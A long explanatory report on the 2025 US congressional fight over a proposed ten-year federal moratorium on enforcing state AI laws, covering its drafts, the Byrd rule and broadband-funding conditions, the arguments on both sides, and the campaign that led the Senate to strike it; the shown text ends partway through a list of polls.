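# The 2025 fight over a ten-year federal moratorium on state AI laws

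## What the moratorium said and how its text changed

The moratorium was a proposed federal ban on enforcing state laws about artificial intelligence. House Republicans added it in May 2025 to the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending package, and set its length at ten years. Senators redrafted it several times in June and removed it on 1 July. By then Congress had passed no general AI law, but states had passed dozens of AI laws on matters such as chatbots, automated decisions about consumers and deepfakes (fabricated images or recordings of real people).

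The moratorium would have relied on preemption, the principle under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause that federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Congress often uses this power. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. Frazier and Thierer (2025), two supporters of the moratorium, explain in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* that it would have been "express" preemption because its text named what states could not enforce.

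The moratorium was part of a bill that moved under budget reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority, without the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats, so a separate bill on state AI laws would have needed Democratic votes. But the Byrd rule excludes provisions from a reconciliation bill if they have no budget effect, or only an incidental one. The Senate parliamentarian, Elizabeth MacDonough, advises whether a provision satisfies the rule, and the Senate needs 60 votes to keep one that fails. Most of the odd features of the moratorium's later drafts come from this rule.

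### The House text

Brett Guthrie of Kentucky, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released the first text on Sunday 11 May, according to *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025). Section 43201 of the bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c) provided that "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce any law or regulation regulating" AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems" for ten years from enactment.

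In *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, Zweifel-Keegan thought the committee had put the spending and the ban in the same section to prepare an argument that the ban satisfied the Byrd rule. Under that argument, the federal government could not modernize its systems efficiently if a "patchwork", the supporters' word for differing AI rules across the fifty states, slowed the spread of commercial AI. He expected critics to find the link contrived.

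The definitions were broad. The version the House later passed, reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), defined an AI system as any data system, hardware, tool or utility that runs even partly on AI. It defined an automated decision system as any computation derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that produces a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making". A conventional statistical model could meet that definition. When the same definition reached the Senate, staff of Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, warned of this and listed insurance algorithms and utility rate models among the things states might no longer oversee.

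The moratorium provided that no state could "enforce" its AI laws for ten years, though legislatures could still have passed new ones. Cantwell, in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, thought few states would bother to pass laws they could not enforce. The text covered "any law or regulation" and had no cut-off date to spare older statutes, so it would have applied to Utah's requirement, in force since May 2024, that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI. Some supporters denied this. The American Innovators Network's *A Federal Pause on State AI Regulation Is the Pro-Innovation Path Forward* maintained that the pause applied only to laws not yet in effect, but the text does not support that claim. The group was right that the moratorium would not have repealed any laws, but existing laws would have been of little use while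 states could not enforce them.

A "rule of construction" then listed what states could still enforce:

- laws whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to streamline licensing, zoning, procurement and similar procedures so as to help its adoption;
- laws that put no substantive requirement on AI (on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or tax, for example), unless federal law imposed the requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same way on other systems with comparable functions;
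- fees and bonds, if they were reasonable, based on cost, and the same for AI as for comparable systems.

Whether a state law would have survived depended mostly on the exception for generally applicable laws, meaning laws that treat AI like other technology. The exception would have spared an ordinary ban on fraud but not Colorado's AI Act, which puts duties on developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. Many statutes would have been suspended only in part. Zweifel-Keegan noted that most of the 19 states with comprehensive privacy laws had special provisions on automated decisions, and concluded that the moratorium would have suspended those provisions and left the rest in force. Similarly, Frazier and Thierer wrote that a state could keep its general privacy law, but an amendment requiring impact assessments only from companies that use AI would be open to challenge.

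Supporters passed over a drafting flaw in the House-passed text, which joined the three tests with "and". On a strict reading, a state law had to meet all three to be exempt, so even a fraud statute would have qualified only if its primary purpose was to ease AI deployment. Frazier and Thierer, like Zweifel-Keegan, treated the tests as alternatives, which is a more sensible reading. The last Senate draft put an "or" between the test for laws that ease deployment and the test for generally applicable laws.

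Before the House voted, Republicans changed the wording in two places. The ban now covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI "entered into interstate commerce", and a new exemption protected any provision whose violation carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would preserve enforcement of laws on child sexual abuse material. The exemption did not cover civil remedies. Arizona punishes deceptive deepfakes of political candidates with a civil penalty, and Cantwell's staff listed that law among those the moratorium would block.

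The Energy and Commerce Committee advanced the moratorium early on 14 May by 29 votes to 24, the IAPP reported, after Democrats failed to remove it. The Markup (2025) reported a vote of 30 to 24 for the committee's vote on the budget bill containing it. The House Budget Committee voted the bill down on 16 May, but Republicans revived it within days. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried again to strike the moratorium in the Rules Committee and lost. On 22 May the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214.

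### The move to broadband grants

Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, released a different text on 5 June. It kept the ten-year term but moved the moratorium into the statute that governs the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 to give states $42.45 billion in grants for internet access. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs BEAD. The text also added $500 million to the program and made AI infrastructure a permitted use.

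The Byrd rule explains why the moratorium was tied to BEAD. A bare order to states has no budget effect, whereas a condition on a federal grant sets terms for federal spending. Weiner, a former chief counsel of NTIA, wrote in *Senate May Force States to Choose Between AI Oversight and Universal Broadband* (2025) that the link to BEAD served in part to get the moratorium past the Senate's rules. Cruz's committee gave a more practical reason in its one-page summary, *Investing in AI and Beating China in the AI Race* (Senate Commerce Committee), saying that BEAD already had the administrative machinery to hand out the new funds.

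The new version, which TCAI printed in full in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), also changed the exemptions. It still exempted generally applicable laws, "such as a body of common law", but no longer required them to treat AI and comparable systems alike. It omitted the exemption for criminal penalties that the House had added weeks earlier.

This first Senate draft still barred states from enforcing their AI laws, whether or not they took new money. The Center for American Progress, in *The Senate's AI Pause May Take Billions in State Broadband Funds Hostage* (2025), judged the provision unlikely to survive the Byrd rule in that form. Cruz's staff then renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause", limited it to states that received program money after enactment, and added $25 million for NTIA to negotiate bulk contracts through which states could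 buy AI infrastructure at a discount. Sources told Axios (2025) that this small sum helped the provision survive the Byrd rule, and Democratic staff explained that individual parts of the section now had a cost estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO).

MacDonough approved the revised text on Saturday 21 June, a ruling that Inside Global Tech (2025) called a surprise. Cruz published it on Wednesday 25 June. That night he and Cantwell met MacDonough, and on Thursday Cantwell told reporters that the parliamentarian had asked for a rewrite, as The Hill reported in *Senate parliamentarian requests AI moratorium be rewritten in 'big, beautiful bill'*. The problem, a source told Axios for *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025), was that the text left unclear whether the condition applied to the new $500 million or to all of BEAD. On Friday 27 June, MacDonough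 again found that the provision satisfied the Byrd rule, and a redrafted text came out the same day.

### Which money was at stake

Cruz held that a state had to pause its AI laws if "and only if," as his committee wrote in its summary, it chose to take a share of the new $500 million. His critics answered that the text also put the original $42.45 billion in BEAD money at risk. The dispute was over three subsections and the meaning of the budget term "obligate." An agency obligates a grant when it commits the money to a recipient, which can happen long before the recipient may spend it. NTIA had obligated all the original BEAD money to the states by the end of 2024, but most states could not draw on the bulk of it until NTIA approved their final plans.

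| Subsection | 5 June text | 25 June text | 29 June text |
|---|---|---|---|
| (q): who may not enforce AI laws | every state eligible for BEAD | states to which NTIA obligates any program money after enactment | states to which NTIA obligates any of the new $500 million |
| (p): money NTIA must withhold from states that do not comply | all program money not yet obligated | program money for the "expenditures" of states and their subgrantees | the new $500 million |
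| (g): states whose grants NTIA may withdraw | any state that breaches (q) | any state that breaches (q) or the bulk-purchase terms | states that took new money and breach either condition |

Cruz's office argued that only the new money could trigger the condition in the 25 June text, because the condition covered funds obligated after enactment and NTIA had already obligated the old money. A spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that CBO had confirmed this (*Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn't Target BEAD Funding*, 2025).

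Bullock and Arnold (2025) accepted much of that argument for subsections (p) and (q) in *The AI Moratorium*, a commentary for the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), a legal research group. They objected to (g), the deobligation clause, which covers withdrawing grant money already committed to a state. The clause applied to "grant funds awarded to an eligible entity", with no limit on when NTIA had awarded them or from which appropriation. A state that took even a small part of the $500 million could therefore lose its entire BEAD grant if NTIA later found a breach, perhaps an accidental one. A state that took none of the $500 million still faced some risk, because NTIA could withdraw its old money on other grounds, such as "an insufficient level of performance", and the state could then get that money back only by accepting the moratorium.

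Cantwell's staff went further in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* (Cantwell), using Utah as an example. Utah had a $317 million BEAD grant and several AI laws. They concluded that the state would have had to certify compliance in its regular BEAD reports even if it never asked for new money. Until it certified, subsection (p) would have kept it from passing any of the $317 million to broadband companies, because (p) covered money obligated for the expenditures of "any other subgrantee". NTIA could then have withdrawn the grant under (g) and offered it again with the moratorium attached, or given it to states that had agreed to the moratorium. The Center for American Progress read (p) in much the same way.

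That reading is harder to support than LawAI's, because it takes "obligated" to cover the later step at which a state commits money to a contractor, and a court might have limited the word to NTIA's own grants. But Weiner argued persuasively that if Cruz had meant to reach only the new $500 million, he could have cross-referenced the paragraph appropriating it. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also weakened Cruz's case when he posted, on the day Cruz published the text, that the bill created "a single national standard for AI". A program that states could freely decline would not have created one.

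The threat of losing BEAD money would have put more pressure on some states than on others. Montana and New York had similar allotments, roughly $630 million and $665 million, but Montana's equaled about 22% of its annual state budget and New York's about 0.3%. The exact shares depend on what counts as the budget, but the gap is wide under any definition. New York could have given up the money to keep its AI laws, despite the political damage in its rural counties, while Montana could hardly have done so.

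The 27 June redraft supplied the missing cross-reference. According to an update by the Center for American Progress, the redraft dealt with nearly every problem the group had raised about the full BEAD fund. In the text as it stood on 29 June, the ban, the withholding of funds and the duty to certify applied only to states that had taken new money. Part of LawAI's objection still held, because a state that took new money could lose its whole grant if it did not comply. Cruz's office did not dispute this. *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reported that by 30 June the office's position was that states could lose BEAD funds only if they had accepted the extra money.

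On those terms, the offer was poor. If NTIA had divided the $475 million left after the bulk-contract set-aside in proportion to the original grants, Montana would have received about $7 million and put $630 million at risk to get it. A cautious governor would have refused the money, and the moratorium would not have bound that state. Cantwell countered that Lutnick might not let states refuse, because he had to approve their broadband plans and could withhold approval until they took the new money. Weiner had already pointed out that NTIA was rewriting BEAD's terms mid-program and that its decisions are unusually hard to challenge in court.

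The redraft also left open who could enforce the moratorium. Subsection (q) was a plain prohibition that did not mention the Commerce Department or expressly limit the penalty to losing grant money. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), the Supreme Court had allowed suits to block state enforcement under similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act, and Bullock and Arnold concluded that private companies could probably enforce the moratorium too. In *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (Arnold and Bullock, 2025), they described two routes. A company expecting a state to sue it could ask a federal court to declare the state law unenforceable, or it could wait for the suit and raise the moratorium as a defense. They thought allowing private enforcement broke the Byrd rule, because a private party's right to sue is not a term of a grant between the federal government and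 a state. As far as they could tell, MacDonough had not ruled on this question.

### The Blackburn–Cruz text

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had opposed the moratorium largely because of her state's ELVIS Act, a 2024 law that protects musicians against imitations of their voices. On 29 June, a compromise she had negotiated with Cruz became public. The US Senate amendment, *Support for Artificial Intelligence Under the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment Program*, cut the pause to five years and listed examples of generally applicable laws that states could still enforce: those on unfair or deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material, rights of publicity, and the protection of a person's name, image, voice or likeness. But the same sentence required such laws to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" on AI models and systems.

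Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in another LawAI commentary, *The AI Moratorium*, that the condition would probably cancel the exemptions. A comma separates it from the list, which suggests that it governs every item and not only the last one, "a body of common law". They also considered this the common-sense reading, since the common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI in particular. The ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so it burdens AI disproportionately, almost by design. The condition might also remove protection from laws that earlier drafts had spared, they wrote, such as laws on facial recognition and data protection. In the Senate Commerce Committee release *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing*, Cantwell said she expected social media companies to use the condition against lawsuits over harm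 to children, by arguing that the suits unduly burdened their recommendation algorithms.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank that backed the moratorium, disagreed. *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* (R Street Institute) argued that generally applicable laws had been exempt from the start and that the new words only gave examples. The institute worried instead that states would disguise AI regulation as general law to qualify for the exception.

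LawAI had the better argument from the text. R Street may well have been right about how states would behave, but its reading leaves the burden test with almost no effect, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. It is harder to say how judges would have ruled, because "generally applicable" has no settled meaning in this setting. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, for example, bans unauthorized copies of a voice made by any technology, but the state plainly passed it because of AI. Bullock (2025), in *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*, later wrote that four specialists might give four different answers on whether such a law qualifies. If LawAI was also right about private enforcement, any company facing one of the named laws could have taken the question to court.

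No court had to answer that question, because the Senate voted 99 to 1 early on 1 July to strike the moratorium from the bill (Mintz, *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill*, 2025).

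## The case for stopping state AI laws

Only one senator voted to keep the moratorium, but the idea behind it had been gaining support for more than a year. Supporters believed that AI needed a single national policy and that dozens of state legislatures were about to make one impossible.

### Where the idea came from

Adam Thierer proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024, in the R Street Institute's *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*. Colorado had just passed its AI Act, and California was considering SB 1047, which would mainly have required the largest AI developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Thierer wanted Congress to act before such laws spread. Unlike the House's moratorium, his would also have blocked new federal rules, including any licensing scheme or general AI regulator. But he expected states to keep authority over some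 of their traditional fields, such as education, insurance and law enforcement.

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but supporters of preemption remained worried because legislators in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts introduced similar bills in 2025. That April, Thierer (2025) told the House Energy and Commerce Committee in *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium* that a moratorium should at least stop states from regulating the power or capabilities of frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

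A bipartisan House task force on AI raised the idea of preempting state laws in December 2024, together with a strong federal standard, according to *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who co-chaired the task force, still insisted in February 2025 that preemption come with a federal standard. "We can't preempt something with nothing," he told a technology conference.

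The Trump administration then asked for public comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and several companies used theirs to seek relief from state laws. OpenAI (2025) proposed giving liability protections, including preemption of state laws on frontier model security such as SB 1047, to companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing and national security. Fortune (2025) pointed out that OpenAI and most of its main rivals had already volunteered for much of this work under President Biden. Google, in its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), asked for preemption of state laws affecting frontier models and a national framework focused on security.

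Lovely collected the other requests. Meta wanted the federal government to preempt state laws that conflicted with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) wanted a federal law overriding state restrictions on model development. The proposal closest to the eventual moratorium came from TechNet, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic. It suggested halting state legislation on the development of frontier models until the federal government adopted national standards. Amazon complained about differing state rules but did not explicitly request preemption. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic, which later opposed the moratorium, mentioned preemption.

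Except for Meta's, these requests focused on frontier models and how companies develop them. The moratorium covered almost every use of AI and didn't replace the state rules with federal ones, so it gave the industry more than most companies had publicly asked for, though they may have privately wanted just as much. A tech lobbyist told Lovely that a16z had pushed openly for the ban, while larger companies also wanted it but worried about looking greedy. The Financial Times reported that by June a lobbyist working for Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta was promoting the moratorium.

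House Republicans had not expected the moratorium to get so far. Obernolte later called it "a messaging amendment" and said he was shocked when it got out of committee, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026).

### Interstate commerce and California

The constitutional argument starts from the Commerce Clause, which gives Congress power over trade among the states. A company can train a model once and offer it everywhere, so a state that regulates how companies build models affects people in the other forty-nine. Obernolte called AI "very clearly an interstate commerce issue". Two days before Guthrie released the House text, Frazier and Thierer (2025) argued in the Lawfare article *1,000 AI Bills* that the framers wrote the clause so that Congress could take the lead on such questions. They accepted that states should regulate matters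 that depend on local knowledge, such as policing and schools, but did not think frontier AI was one of them.

California was their main worry, because so many leading developers work there. They wrote that SB 1047 would in effect have let one state dictate AI development nationwide. In testimony to the House, Thierer called this the "Sacramento Effect", after the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of companies to apply European Union rules worldwide. Guthrie likewise said that the United States would not be competitive if it regulated "like Europe or California". Some conservatives also complained that voters in Republican states would end up living under the values of Democratic ones.

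The argument is strong for frontier models. Even the Carnegie Endowment (2025), which thought universal preemption probably unnecessary for now, saw model development as the best case for federal rules. The argument is much weaker for most of what the moratorium covered. If a state limits how its landlords use software to set rents, or how its candidates use deepfakes, other states will barely be affected. Frazier and Thierer replied that even a local ban on a pricing algorithm could have national effects, but by that standard Congress would have to take over much of ordinary consumer law. Carnegie also found no state on the verge of setting national policy for AI as a whole. Colorado had passed a sweeping law, but other states had so far declined to follow, and Colorado's leaders were considering revisions before it took effect.

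The Senate's final drafts would also have done little to stop AI laws in California, which could easily have afforded to turn down the new broadband money. Lovely noted that the states most tempted to take it were Republican ones, which were less likely to regulate AI anyway.

### A thousand bills

Frazier and Thierer counted 1,000 AI bills in a little over four months of 2025, most of them in state legislatures. Thierer counted 743 in all of 2024. They expected vague terms such as "reasonable care" and "high-risk" to create more uncertainty as more states adopted them. They also pointed to New York's RAISE Act, then a pending bill on frontier developers, which called for a yearly inspection by an outside auditor. They argued that if a handful of states passed their own versions, AI companies would soon need different auditors in different states, each applying its own measures.

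Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate Commerce Committee in May that it was very difficult to imagine complying with fifty sets of rules. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who signed Colorado's AI Act, had warned that a patchwork of state AI laws would deter competition and asked Congress for a national approach.

Most bills never become law, though. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that shared the supporters' worries, counted more than 160 state AI laws, some of which the moratorium would have left alone. Cato's total included laws that only set up studies of the technology. Public Citizen, a consumer group, found that the moratorium would probably preempt more than 200 laws. Its figure may be higher because the laws the moratorium would block could include laws on automated decisions that were not written with AI in mind.

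Counting the bills also gives little idea of what they contained. Frazier and Thierer wrote that most of them sought to regulate AI "preemptively", before any harm occurred, but they gave no breakdown. They approved of some, such as Montana's law protecting access to computing power and bills to study how state agencies use AI. They objected mainly to bills on frontier models and bills on algorithmic discrimination (unfair treatment by automated systems). By their own account, a coalition of lawmakers from more than 45 states had coordinated the leading discrimination bills to try to create a uniform law. That was an effort to prevent a patchwork, and Thierer's 2024 proposal had recommended agreements among states if a national framework proved impossible.

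Lovely asked supporters online for two state AI laws that a company could not obey at the same time. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute, answered that state legislation used 57 different definitions of AI. Lovely replied that rules can be inconsistent without contradicting each other, and Chilson offered no example of a true conflict. The most plausible conflict Lovely discussed was between Colorado's requirement to keep hiring data as proof of nondiscrimination and Californians' right to have their data deleted, but California's law lets companies keep data that another law requires them to keep.

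Lovely was right about contradictions between state laws, but the supporters' argument does not depend on them. A company operating in twenty states may have to check twenty definitions to learn whether its product counts as AI, even if it can obey every law at once. Lovely answered that companies typically follow the strictest rules that apply to them. Doing so saves them work, but it also means that the strictest state sets the rule for everyone, which is much of the complaint about California.

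Supporters said state AI laws would hurt small firms most, because small firms cannot afford large legal departments. a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* made this argument about model development. But SB 1047 mainly covered the largest developers and the RAISE Act covered developers of powerful models, so few startups would have had to comply with either. The argument fits Colorado's law better, because that law also covers businesses that only use AI.

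Neither the Lawfare article nor Thierer's comments to the House put a dollar figure on these burdens. In September 2025, after the Senate vote, Thierer cited an essay by Will Rinehart on what AI legislation might cost. Uncertainty about the costs made it hard to justify suspending every state's AI laws for ten years, though supporters could fairly say that nobody can measure the cost of complying with a law before it takes effect, and Colorado's had not yet done so.

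### Competition with China

Cruz and Guthrie put China at the center of their case. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1, a reasoning model that OpenAI judged at best on par with several American ones. OpenAI told the administration that the American lead was narrowing. Cruz said in March 2025 that putting government in charge of AI innovation "would almost ensure America loses the race". Andreessen Horowitz warned that if state rules slowed American developers, users would turn to foreign products.

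Lovely objected that China regulates AI far more strictly than the United States does. In June 2025, for example, Chinese companies disabled image recognition in their chatbots during the national college entrance exams. Despite such restrictions, Chinese companies had reportedly cut the American lead from years to months. Strict rules can therefore coexist with fast progress. But China's main AI rules are national, and the moratorium's supporters wanted a single national policy, so China's example does not show that fifty sets of state rules would be harmless.

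OpenAI had a more specific argument, which Lovely's objection does not answer. It wrote that state laws are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so they could burden only the American side of the race. This is plausible for models that anyone can download, since a state has little power over a developer with no American offices. How much it matters depends on how much state laws would slow American companies, and the moratorium's supporters had little evidence of that. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, a reply to Frazier and Thierer, accused them of exaggerating the costs of regulation and minimizing the harms of having none.

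### Relying on existing law

When critics said the moratorium would leave people unprotected, supporters answered that general laws already covered many of the harms AI could cause. In their guide to the moratorium, Frazier and Thierer listed laws on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products. They quoted Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, as saying there was no AI exemption from the laws on the books. If a new problem appeared, a state could still pass another generally applicable law.

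This is a good answer for fraud, where the harm is the same whatever tool the fraudster uses. But such drafting would have been difficult, as one of their own examples shows. They suggested that instead of passing a law on AI-driven discrimination in lending, a state could strengthen its discrimination law for "all automated decision-making systems used in lending". The House text might have blocked that too, since it also covered automated decision systems.

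Existing law is also a poor substitute for a bill like SB 1047, because ordinary liability law does not require developers to put safeguards against catastrophe in place before releasing a model. Courts can award damages after a model has hurt someone, and the threat of a lawsuit may make developers more careful.

### Time for Congress to act

The bill contained no standard for AI companies to meet, although Lutnick had said that it created a single national one. Supporters expected Congress to write a standard later. Thierer would have preferred comprehensive preemption at once, but he doubted that Congress could agree on a federal framework and offered the moratorium as a way around that problem. On the eve of the Senate vote, Bradley (2025), the chief policy officer of the US Chamber of Commerce, wrote that a pause would give Congress time to develop national rules. A commentary from the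 American Enterprise Institute argued that a pause would also put more pressure on Congress to legislate, because lawmakers could no longer excuse inaction by pointing to the states' activity as proof that the system was working.

Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, had heard similar promises before. He told Lovely that companies had also warned of a patchwork when California passed its privacy law in 2018, and that six years later Congress had still not passed a national one. Wiener blamed companies that asked for federal rules while lobbying to stop them. AEI could reply that state privacy laws had reduced the pressure on Congress to act. But a ten-year moratorium would have weakened the industry's reasons to support a federal law, because companies could have avoided state AI laws for a decade by keeping Congress from acting.

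Lovely's further claim that Congress had never really preempted state laws without passing federal rules to fill the gap goes too far. Lovely contrasted the moratorium with the national food labeling standards of 1990 and the trucking law of 1994, but Frazier and Thierer describe the trucking law as one that preempted the states' economic regulation of motor carriers, which makes it closer to a precedent for their side. Their best example is the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on electronic commerce and put no federal tax in their place. Congress made it permanent in 2016. Thierer also cited a 2004 law on commercial spaceflight, but that law restrained federal regulators, not states, so it was a better precedent for the original 2024 proposal than for the moratorium.

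The precedents that supporters cited were all much narrower than the moratorium. Trucking companies and airlines still had to meet federal safety rules after Congress displaced state economic regulation, and the internet law dealt only with taxes. None of these laws suspended state safety rules for an industry that had no federal safety regulator.

Obernolte has since returned to the position he took in February 2025. A year later he said he hoped to avoid another moratorium and to pass preemption and federal rules "in the same piece of legislation". Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who co-chaired the task force with him, was also open to preemption but said state law "can't simply be replaced with nothing" (Saxena, 2025). In June 2026 Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill for a federal framework, the Great American AI Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte,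 2026).

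## The case against, and the campaign that defeated the moratorium

Many of the moratorium's opponents would have accepted a federal law that overrode state AI laws if it replaced them with other rules. Marsha Blackburn, who eventually sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, wanted Congress to pass "federally preemptive legislation" on children's online safety and privacy first, according to *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). The opponents' common complaint was that the House had offered no federal protection in exchange for the state laws it would suspend, but they wanted to protect quite different things.

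### What the opponents wanted to protect

State officials were defending their states' existing laws and power to pass more. Forty attorneys general from both parties called the moratorium "irresponsible" in a letter to Congress, StateScoop reported. They argued it would leave AI "entirely unregulated at any level", according to the Arizona Attorney General's Office. One of them, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, a Democrat and former member of Congress, campaigned against the moratorium. He did not expect Congress to use a pause to act, and told Axios (2025) that it would "abdicate", as it had on privacy and social media.

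Republican officials were in a more awkward position, because they supported the rest of the bill. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, told Woolf for *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the moratorium would undo AI laws her legislature had just passed to protect children, and that legislators couldn't respond for two years. Eric Lucero, a Republican legislator in Minnesota, answered the complaint about a patchwork of state laws by noting that many other industries already cope with different state and local rules.

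These officials often spoke of states' rights, which was a weak constitutional claim because of the Commerce Clause. Jackson's point about Congress's record was harder to answer. Cruz could cite one recent exception, a law he had steered through Congress that spring against sharing nude images of people, real or AI-generated, without their consent.

Child-safety groups and recording artists cared most about particular statutes, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, is suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity" (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Most drafts would still have allowed ordinary liability suits, so her objection applied mainly to the new chatbot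 laws that states were writing.

Unions and consumer groups saw the moratorium as a favor to large companies. The longshore workers' union feared losing state rules on automation in ports and warehouses. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, called the final Blackburn–Cruz text "dangerously worse" than the original, despite its shorter term, because the new burden test could block even common-law claims for fraud or negligence.

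AI safety groups, which worry mainly about severe harm from advanced systems, objected to the length of the pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known version of this argument in the New York Times on 5 June. He understood the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument", The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* reported. He believed that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune (2025)). He wanted Congress to write transparency rules for AI companies instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

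This was the most persuasive objection, because it holds even if you accept the supporters' whole case for national rules. If the technology might be unrecognizable in a few years, ten years is a long time to stop states from responding, especially with no federal agency ready to take over. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican with little else in common with Amodei, made much the same argument, writing that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years.

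Greene belonged to the populist wing of Trump's movement, which distrusted the technology companies. Many conservatives were still angry at social media companies for suppressing speech during the pandemic and around elections, according to the Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer who runs the Article III Project, called the moratorium "AI amnesty". Josh Hawley, a Missouri senator, asked what would become of accountants, factory workers and truck drivers. Salon (2025) reported that Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, warned listeners to his *War Room* podcast about the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI improves itself beyond human control.

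### Letters, petitions and advertising

The campaign began before the House voted. On 21 May, Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, joined Common Sense Media and two other children's and youth groups in leading a letter from 77 organizations, according to Common Sense Media (2025). In June, 260 state legislators from all fifty states signed another letter. Encode said a South Carolina Republican and a South Dakota Democrat led it.

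Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safeguards, helped organize the legislators and a coalition of more than 130 groups, according to MacKenzie's *Senate Votes Down AI Law Moratorium in Reconciliation Bill*. ARI also helped gather over 25,000 petitions. On 26 June, it presented Republican legislators from states including Utah, Ohio, Tennessee and Montana to the press, according to MacKenzie's *GOP State Lawmakers Push Back on AI Law Moratorium*. The next day, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, sent congressional leaders a separate letter. They praised Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" but would not give up their power to protect their citizens.

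Demand Progress (2025), a progressive advocacy group, led a coalition of more than 140 organizations and said its campaigns had moved over 100,000 people to warn Congress about AI policy. It also worked with Encode and the Tech Oversight Project to track senators' votes and alert their constituents. The totals for different campaigns shouldn't be added together. ARI, for example, also helped organize a joint petition that had passed 60,000 names by 17 June, according to Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate* (2025). Sources also differ on the number of attorneys general. Blackburn, in *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win*, counted 37.

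The range of the signatories probably mattered more than their number. The Markup (2025) reported that the Teamsters, the NAACP, the National Association of Evangelicals and the Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, all opposed the moratorium. Cruz had also linked the moratorium to broadband grants, which let opponents warn rural states about their internet funding. Axios judged that Cruz's tactic had backfired.

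Supporters of the moratorium also campaigned. The American Edge Project, which Meta has backed with tens of millions of dollars, told Punchbowl News that it was spending seven figures on cable and digital advertising, Lovely reported in Obsolete. Its recent advertisements showed American manufacturers using AI and warned about China. The American Innovators Network lobbied Senate offices and sent the public targeted emails, calls and texts, according to The Texas Tribune (2025). Cruz's committee circulated endorsements from groups such as Americans for Prosperity, the conservative network founded by the Koch brothers. Among the opponents, the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group based in Texas, planned advertisements on Fox News streaming and Newsmax to remind conservatives that Cruz had once expressed alarm about AI "going rogue".

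Each side had polls to cite, and the results depended heavily on the questions:

- YouGov asked 763 people who had voted in 2024 whether they supported "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating AI for ten years". Opponents outnumbered supporters by three to one, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin*.
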